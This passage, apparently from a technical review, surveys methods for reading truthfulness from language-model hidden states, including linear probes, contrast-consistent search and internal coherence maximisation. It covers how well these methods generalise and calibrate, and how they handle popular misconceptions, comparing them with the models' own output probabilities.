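Calling the probe directions "orthogonal" is an exaggeration. A hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be evidence of considerable overlap. A single probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, which also suggests overlap. But performance dropped substantially when a probe was trained on six sets and tested on the seventh. A shared direction that works for every set may well exist, but researchers could not find it without labelled examples from the set they wanted to test.

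The two studies also differ in their labels. Most of Bao and colleagues' statements were written to be true or false, whereas Azizian and colleagues had the model answer each question and labelled its answer as right or wrong. The second kind of label is closer to what P(IK) predicts. It is also harder to predict, because a model's own wrong answers tend to be more plausible to it than a false statement such as "Paris is in Egypt". Misconceptions that a model repeats are among these harder cases.

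### Directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both camps are right, because hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. On this account, a probe trained on one domain combines these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains depends on the mix.

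One study tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: true by definition, true as a fact about the world, logically true, true within a work of fiction, and ethically right. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest.

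The failures are less damaging than they sound because the labels in these tests mark whether a statement counts as a lie, which can differ from whether it is false. When the instruction is to be dishonest, a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as expected if it had partly learned to classify true statements as lies. A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every one.

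They also improved on the comparison of directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to every dimension, but hidden states barely vary along most of them: their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Differences between two probes along the other dimensions can't affect how they classify anything. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

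$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A, \mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is therefore risky to conclude from a low ordinary cosine that two tasks have separate signals for truth.

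To show that narrow directions exist too, they removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes still worked well within their own domain, but their performance fell towards chance elsewhere. Surprisingly, steering the model by shifting hidden states along a narrow direction made it more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction may be easy for a probe to read but play little part in how the model produces its answers.

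Probes can fail because they read too early a layer, not only because their training domain is too narrow. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Judging such a statement takes counting as well as recall. Probes could not detect whether these statements were true until late layers, as with arithmetic, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly. If a model has not computed whether a statement is true by the layer a probe reads, no choice of training statements can help.

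### Changes of wording

Most transfer tests keep the probe and change the statements. If accuracy falls, either the hidden states no longer separate true from false, or they do so along a direction that the probe has not learned. Haller and colleagues distinguished the two by training new probes on the altered statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, rearranged them to sound like the film character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They then compared the probes' AUROC with the perplexity of the altered text:

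$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the tokens of the statement. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable, so the researchers used it to estimate how unlike the training text a statement was.

True and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose, in all four model families and on all four datasets, including TruthfulQA. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, P(True), which uses the model's output, declined faster than either kind of probe, with a standardised slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the network probe. The decline also appeared on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording.

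Some of the decline may come from the alterations themselves, because an automatic translation or negation can garble a statement so that its label no longer fits. Still, the results suggest that testing misconceptions only in their stock wording may overstate a probe's accuracy. "Humans use only 10% of their brains" appears in many texts that debunk it, so a probe might classify that exact sentence correctly but misclassify a clumsy paraphrase.

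### What differences in training data can explain

Most of the conflicting results make sense if a probe learns whatever distinguishes the true statements from the false ones in its training set. If the training set has only affirmative statements, association and truth coincide, so the probe picks up both. Adding negated statements breaks the link, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved transfer. If the questions all come from one domain, the probe can't separate truth from anything else peculiar to right answers in that domain. Poulis and colleagues cite a study in which probes trained on a single task failed to generalise but improved with training on more than 40 datasets. The joint training by Ying and colleagues had a similar effect.

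The same algebra applies to misconceptions. As a simplification, suppose that hidden states have one coordinate for truth, with strength $g$, and another for popular belief, with strength $c$. In a training set of plain facts, nearly every true statement is also widely believed, so a difference-of-means probe gives weight to both coordinates. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true but less widely believed than the same claim about Sydney, so the Canberra statement is at $(+g, -c)$ and the Sydney statement is at $(-g, +c)$. The probe ranks them correctly only if $g$ is larger than $c$.

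Training on misconceptions alone has the opposite problem. In TruthfulQA the false answers tend to be the popular ones, so a probe could score well by treating popularity as a sign of falsehood. Li and colleagues' probes may have done this to some extent. A training set should include surprising truths as well as misconceptions and plain facts, so that popular and unpopular claims are equally likely to be true. Popularity would then no longer help the probe predict truth, just as association no longer helps once negated statements are added.

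Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and fact. Their test sets did not separate the two.

### True, false or neither

All the probes so far give every statement a place on one scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information about a statement. If it never learned anything about the city of Bissau, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false in the answer key but neither true nor false as far as the model is concerned. They define three cases using the support that the model's knowledge $K$ gives to a statement $\phi$ and to its negation $\neg\phi$:

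- True, if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold.
- False, if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold.
- Neither, if both fall short.

They made examples of the third kind by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The other statements are about real cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and include both affirmative and negated forms.

Their probe, called sAwMIL, also drops the assumption that the last token holds the signal. It takes the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement and learns which of them matter, given only a label for the whole. A first classifier scores every token, the method keeps the highest-scoring ones from the part of the statement that decides its truth (such as the country name), and a second classifier trains on those. The researchers build one such probe for each class and convert the three scores $z_k$ into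 probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Conformal prediction then turns the scores into a set of possible labels. The researcher runs the probe on labelled statements that it did not train on and records how badly each correct label fits the probe's scores. For a new statement, the set includes every label that fits at least as well as the correct labels usually did. If the new statement comes from the same population as the labelled ones, the set $C(x)$ contains the correct label $y$ with a guaranteed probability:

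$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label. A set with one label is a confident prediction, a set with several labels means the probe is uncertain which of them is correct, and an empty set means the statement is unlike anything in the labelled data.

Across 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL classified statements more accurately than the older probes and transferred better between the three topics. The researchers also applied conformal prediction to the older probes, counting a statement as "neither" when the prediction set did not contain exactly one label. These probes still often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. The directions sAwMIL found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which suggests that a low score for truth is not the same as a high score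 for falsehood.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted hidden states along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the difference of means, whose directions had seemed very influential in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

A third category, "neither", would be useful for misconceptions. It could describe a model that has learned Sydney as Australia's capital from some texts and Canberra from others, and so may not give either claim enough support. But the probe learned this category from invented names, so it may be detecting unfamiliar words rather than a lack of support. If so, it might not work for Sydney and Canberra, which are both familiar. The researchers call for tests with more natural examples.

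The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent errors on misconceptions either, because it applies only to the average over all statements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are misconceptions. The method could exclude the correct label for all 50, and for 50 ordinary statements, and still include it for the guaranteed 90% of statements.

### Whether a probe's numbers are probabilities

A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't necessarily a probability. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, many probes measure distance from a boundary, and the logistic function only converts that distance to a number between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe fails to detect what the model represents.

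Logistic regression has some calibration built in. If the penalty leaves $b$ alone, the best fit always satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

so the average probability on the training statements equals the share that are true. But when a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, as it often can with thousands of dimensions, log loss keeps falling as the weights grow and every probability moves towards 0 or 1. Only the penalty $\lambda$ stops this. How confident the probe sounds is then partly the researcher's choice.

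Probes can still be well calibrated on new examples of the kind they were trained on. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 144,000 attempts at hard problems by two Qwen3 models, to predict whether each attempt would end in the right answer. On problems the probe had not seen, the ECE before any correction was 0.014 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.024 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

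The probe was well calibrated, but it may have found little in the hidden states beyond what the written reasoning showed. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, while a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) also used mathematics problems and Qwen3 models. Their probe reads the hidden state before and after the model asks a question about its own partial solution, and estimates how often the solution will turn out right. The probe's Brier score fell from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest, and they describe it as reasonably calibrated.

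Brier scores are hard to interpret here because larger models solve more problems. On one of the test sets, majority-vote accuracy without the questions was 76.5% for the smallest model and 88.5% for the largest. If solutions were right at those rates, a constant forecast equal to the accuracy would score 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.10 for the largest. By that rough standard, the probe beats the constant forecast for the smallest model but not for the largest, and the Brier score may fall more because the larger models are more accurate than because the probe is better.

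A change of subject harms a probe's calibration more easily than its ranking of statements. Suppose a probe gives true statements log-odds of 2 and false ones −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. On a new topic, something unrelated to truth raises every score by 3. The log-odds become 5 and 1, and the probabilities 0.99 and 0.73. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the probe now classifies every statement as true. P(IK) had a milder version of this problem when it was trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

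In Bao and colleagues' transfer tests, adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the probes' ranking but often did not improve their calibration. For the logistic probe, the examples improved ranking but worsened calibration on science questions and on yes/no questions with a source text. The researchers attribute the worse calibration to overconfidence. The best-calibrated probe on exam and trivia questions was a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side. It used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to convert scores into probabilities.

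Even within its own domain, a well-calibrated probe can give high scores to errors on problems the model almost never solves. Subhnil and colleagues divided wrong attempts by whether the model could have succeeded. The probe for the larger model gave a probability of 0.5 or more to 47% of the wrong attempts where another try would probably have worked, and to 80% of those where the model almost never solved the problem from the start. A misconception that a model repeats in every sample resembles the second group. The probe could still have a low ECE because wrong attempts were a minority of the data, as misconceptions are in a broad quiz.

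## Probes trained without labels

A probe trained on labels learns from any errors in them. In the earlier picture, hidden states have one coordinate for truth and one for popular belief, each with a strength of 1. Suppose the two conflict on one statement in ten. A difference-of-means probe trained on correct labels gives truth a weight of 2 and belief a weight of 1.6, so it scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" at −0.4 and classifies it as false. If the people labelling the statements share the popular errors, the weights swap, and the probe scores the same statement at +0.4 and classifies it as true.

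Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes a general problem with training on human labels. A model may have learned facts that the people judging it get wrong. Training a system to match those people's answers can produce one that predicts what a person would say instead of reporting what the model has learned. Where the labels contain errors, predicting what people would say fits them better than reporting what the model has learned, so collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help.

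In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe on hidden states without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses the logical rule that a clear-cut yes/no question has exactly one correct answer.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher starts with a list of yes/no questions and writes out both answers to each:

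- $x_i^+$: "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes"
- $x_i^-$: "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No"

The model reads both texts, and the researcher records the hidden state $\phi$ at the last token of each. The two hidden states differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. A probe could separate every pair perfectly by detecting the word "Yes", which would be useless. To prevent this, the researcher subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own group:

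$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Both groups now have an average of zero, so the last word alone should no longer separate them. The probe has the same form as a labelled one and differs only in what training minimises. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probe's outputs on the two texts, the loss for one question is

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

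and training minimises its average over all the questions. The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
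| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each loss rules out a trivial solution that the other allows. A probe could reach zero consistency loss by outputting 0.5 for every input, and zero confidence loss by outputting 0 for every input. After training, the probe's final score for a question is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 for the outputs in the top row.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues settled this by scoring both possibilities against the test labels and keeping the more accurate one, which takes only one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a method that doesn't use labels. If the probe puts two statements, A and B, on opposite sides, one of them must be false. The combined statement "A and B" is then false too, so whichever side the probe puts it on means "false".

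Minimizing the loss also does not ensure that the outputs are calibrated probabilities. Suppose a probe assigns 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" on a set of questions, and "Yes" is right for 70% of them. The probe is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its loss is 0.09, and changing the outputs to 1 and 0 would reduce the loss to zero. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

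### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They compared CCS with probes trained on labels and with the models' own output probabilities, with the threshold set so that half the answers fell on each side. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
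|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than the output probabilities, but without T5 the difference would be just under 2 points. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. It was 12.5 points less accurate than the labelled probes, though some of that gap may have nothing to do with truth, because labels also teach a probe what the task is.

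A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly higher than the average from training and testing on the same dataset. The direction the probe finds therefore can't be specific to one task's labels.

There is also some evidence that CCS uses information that the model's outputs don't contain. In one test with DeBERTa, the researchers put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the review, so that the output at the end should contain little information about whether the word was right. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for the outputs.

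In the experiment closest to the latent-knowledge problem, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question to mislead the model, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. If a model imitates this text, its answers should get worse even though its knowledge hasn't changed. UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

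Three details weaken this result. UnifiedQA was the only model whose outputs became much less accurate. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, as the researchers acknowledge, so the prefix of false answers may have disrupted the model because it was unusual rather than because the answers were false. CCS kept its accuracy only on hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. On hidden states from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as that of the outputs.

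None of the ten datasets tests misconceptions. They cover review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence follows from another, the endings of short stories, questions about a passage, and everyday common sense, where the right answer is nearly always also the popular one.

### Popular belief passes the same test

CCS relies on the idea that few features other than truth reverse when a "Yes" becomes a "No". Popular belief does, however. Consider what two ideal probes would output for the question about Sydney:

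| Feature the probe reads | $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What most people believe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both probes also score zero on every ordinary fact. No amount of further training on this loss would favour one over the other.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the difficulty extends to every yes/no feature of a question. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The outputs sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, and the probe's verdict on each question is $h(q)$.

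A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. If you take any trained probe and replace both outputs by 1 minus their value on the questions where you want a different verdict, the new probe gives the verdicts you chose with the same loss. The theorem requires a small correction to the loss, because the original favours low outputs for no good reason. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but the reversed outputs of 0.1 and 0.8 give a loss of only 0.02.

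The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. A model's hidden states may well have no direction for whether a statement has an even number of letters. Popular belief is a more plausible alternative to truth, because representing it should help a model predict text. Which feature CCS finds then depends on how prominent each one is in the hidden states, which experiments would have to determine.

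Farquhar and colleagues ran several tests, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In the simplest, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review in a sentiment test. The CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

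In a more realistic version, the researchers inserted a character's randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Misconceptions pose a similar problem, because much of the training text endorses claims that many people believe. But the researchers point out that the probes may simply have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

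In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It included examples of this, but not her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies while classifying other topics well. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic.

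One of those methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, it averaged 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' tests, only 1.1 points below CCS, without a consistency loss. Emmons argued from this in 2023 that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's success and that the loss contributes little. In support of this view, Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. If Emmons is right, CCS works when truth happens to be the largest remaining difference between the paired texts.

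Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that labelled probes lose accuracy on statements with "not", also tested CCS. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and concluded that consistency alone can't guarantee a probe for truth. Negation is a particular problem for CCS because, if every $x^-$ is the $x^+$ statement with "not" added, the presence of "not" reverses between the two as reliably as truth does. Only the normalisation step then guards against a probe that detects "not" instead of truth.

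### Whether truth-like features are few

Burns anticipated the objection about other features in 2022, arguing that a model may represent what people believe as well as what is true, but probably represents few features that behave like truth in this way. A researcher could run a search such as CCS repeatedly to list them all, then use some further property to pick out the right one. For example, on questions that nobody can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should give a confident prediction.

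That test requires a model that encodes knowledge people lack. Burns suspected that the models of the time represented roughly what a person would call true and nothing more. If so, CCS could not have found a separate direction for truth in them.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features pass the test. Representing what different political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions think helps a model predict text from the internet. Under each of these sets of beliefs, a statement and its negation get opposite answers, so each set could pass. Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn personas for different kinds of writer is another reason to expect many such features.

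The number of features may matter less than whether a search can list them. Ten well-chosen questions with known answers could narrow up to 1,024 candidate features to one, if each question eliminated half of those remaining. Questions about misconceptions are ideal for this. If two candidates differ only on whether Sydney is Australia's capital, checking an atlas shows which one matches popular belief rather than fact. This method would use a few labels, but only carefully checked ones.

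Listing the candidates looks harder. A search can turn up more than one, as Farquhar and colleagues note by citing 2023 work by Roger, who found several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. But the list may not include a feature for truth, particularly if that feature is much weaker than the others.

### Internal coherence maximisation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the most successful method since CCS. ICM is not a probe, but it addresses the same problem by searching for labels instead of using hidden states. Given a list of claims, it looks for the set of "True" and "False" labels that a base model scores as most coherent overall. The researchers then use those labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

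The score has two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt, read off the log probability of the remaining label, and add up the results:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

where $D$ is the whole set of claims $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. The other part, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that both have the label "True". The total is

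$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 50 at first. Consider four claims: that Australia's capital is Sydney, that it is Canberra, that Walt Disney's body was frozen, and that it was cremated. The table compares three ways to label them, with invented probabilities. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labelling | Sydney | Canberra | Frozen | Cremated | Probability of each label given the rest | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
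|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | False | True | False | True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Popular belief | True | False | True | False | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| All true | True | True | True | True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

Labelling everything "True" gets the highest score here, despite its contradictions, because the pattern is so easy to predict. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many inconsistent labels, so ICM fixes contradictions as it assigns labels. When two labels conflict, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.

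After ICM has repaired the contradictions, the labels could still follow either truth or popular belief, since both are consistent. ICM chooses the true labels in the example only because the invented probabilities favour them. If the model found it easier to predict labels that follow popular belief, ICM would choose those. Its advantage over CCS is that it should give a low score to an arbitrary rule, such as labelling statements by whether they have an even number of letters, because a language model could hardly guess such a rule from examples.

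Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

- Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
- Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
- Repair any contradictions this causes.
- Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by $\Delta \le 0$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

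The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2 when $T$ is 10, but only a 14% chance when $T$ is 1. It can therefore move away from a bad set of labels early on. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

Fine-tuning the base model Llama 3.1 70B on the labels ICM found for TruthfulQA gave an accuracy of 90.9% on new questions, close to the 92.0% from the benchmark's own labels. Labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9%, CCS reached 63.0%, and the base model without fine-tuning scored about 60%. The claim that ICM beats human labels comes from a different task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, where ICM's labels gave 68.0% and crowdworkers' labels gave 65.5%.

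The TruthfulQA figures suggest that a base model can separate most of the benchmark's misconceptions from its correct answers without anyone telling it which is which. Another possible explanation is that Llama had seen TruthfulQA in training. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the training text, but they argue that the model's poor accuracy without fine-tuning makes this less worrying. Cues in the answers' wording could also have helped, because they too would make the labels easier to predict from one another.

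Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task people do poorly, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, and ICM reached about 80%, as high as fine-tuning on the correct labels. ICM's labels therefore need not copy people's errors, but this result may not extend to misconceptions, where people agree on a wrong answer that the model could have learned. Here the annotators were mostly guessing, so there was no popular error to learn.

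ICM's score does not refer to truth. Researchers have used the same formula to label helpfulness and the sex of an author, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply it to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The labels it finds depend on which concept the task makes most salient to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates mutual predictability to a similar measure of coherence in which each label depends only on the labels before it. Neither measure penalises a set of false beliefs that fit together.

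*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by the same researchers, describes two limits of ICM. It can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. For example, it did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. It also can't handle long texts, because the labelled examples have to fit in one prompt, although a later version avoids this by fine-tuning the model on them.

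### Re-tests in 2026

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found a flaw in how ICM was tested on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe a rule that two different answers can't both be true, but TruthfulQA questions often have several correct answers. In practice, ICM's consistency check used the answer key, requiring two answers to a question to get the same label if the key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise.

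This leaks information. For example, the key lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, so the check allows only "all true" or "all false". A model that labels Rome correctly with high confidence then gets the other three right automatically, including Saint Petersburg, which it might well have mislabeled because that city does not host a national government.

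The 90.9% result is therefore not strictly label-free. But the leak probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wen and colleagues report that removing the consistency check made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting four examples with random labels in the prompt raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 13 points. Random labels carry no information about which claims are misconceptions, so the examples must have helped by making the task clearer. The starting accuracy was also low partly because the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict numbers.

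In each round of the best simple method, the model labels some claims, the researchers enforce consistency, and those labels become the examples for the next round. Across the three main datasets, this closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt with correctly labelled examples. The method used the same leaking check on TruthfulQA for comparison. Without the check, each round of relabelling still brought TruthfulQA accuracy closer to what correct labels achieve.

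This evidence matters more for misconceptions than ICM's exact score. A base model can do very poorly when simply asked whether a TruthfulQA answer is true, but much better once it has been shown what the task looks like. The quarter of TruthfulQA answers in which the model was initially most confident was also significantly more accurate than the rest.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results. They used the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but label accuracy on the helpfulness test rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the blog posts, it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. A user without labels would not know to stop at the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report trying ICM on TruthfulQA, and one of Wen's co-authors had earlier replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model.

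### Tests with stronger distractions

The results above come from datasets where truth, or something close to it, is probably the most prominent difference between the claims. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where truth is not the most prominent difference, and tested CCS, PCA and repeated relabelling on Llama 3.1 base models. They used relabelling instead of ICM because it needs less compute and its labels are about as accurate.

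Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt to a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. These results fit the idea that the methods find the most prominent feature, and that an endorsement is more prominent than punctuation or tense.

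Their most relevant test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. With a prompt about leaning, every method's predictions tracked leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, they still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy, except when the method combined many PCA directions. The methods thus detected who would make a claim more readily than whether it was true. This is relevant to misconceptions because they, like political claims, are statements that some people firmly believe, though the two are not the same.

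Every claim on a list of misconceptions is false, so the correct answer to each question is "No". Normalising away the effect of the last word should therefore also remove the difference between true and false answers. Canavan and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems. To their surprise, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the solutions in the training set were wrong as they did with a balanced set. Both did significantly worse when all the solutions were right. Training CCS on a list of misconceptions might therefore work, but mixing in true claims is safer.

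Adding labels from an easy task did not solve these problems. The researchers trained probes on comparisons between numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, with and without the CCS loss. Some combinations resisted some distractions, but none was reliable. Normalising separate clusters of statements to cancel distracting features did not change their conclusions.

Their last test measured confidence on a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics. A method that gave every opinion the same middling score would reach about 100%, and one that was equally confident about both would reach 50%. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an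 AUROC above 0.8, but every method stayed below 60% for the variance share. The researchers say the mixture is artificial, and some methods may simply have distinguished mathematics from politics. Even so, the methods were nearly as confident about opinions as about mathematics, which leaves little reason to treat a high score as a high probability of truth.

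## Direct comparisons of probes with the model's own output

To find out whether a model contains information about truth that its output doesn't reflect, researchers have to score the same statements with a probe and with the model's own output. An accurate probe isn't enough, because the output might separate true statements from false ones equally well. The result also depends on whether they use the written answer, the probability of an answer, or P(True) as the output.

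### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues compared probes with the model's own output on TruthfulQA. They tested 11 models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion. They gave each model a question followed by a correct or incorrect reference answer, and a linear probe classified the answer as correct or incorrect from the hidden state at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and test data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B.

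For four of the models, they also report three methods that use the output, along with the label-free probe CCS:

| AUROC on TruthfulQA | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

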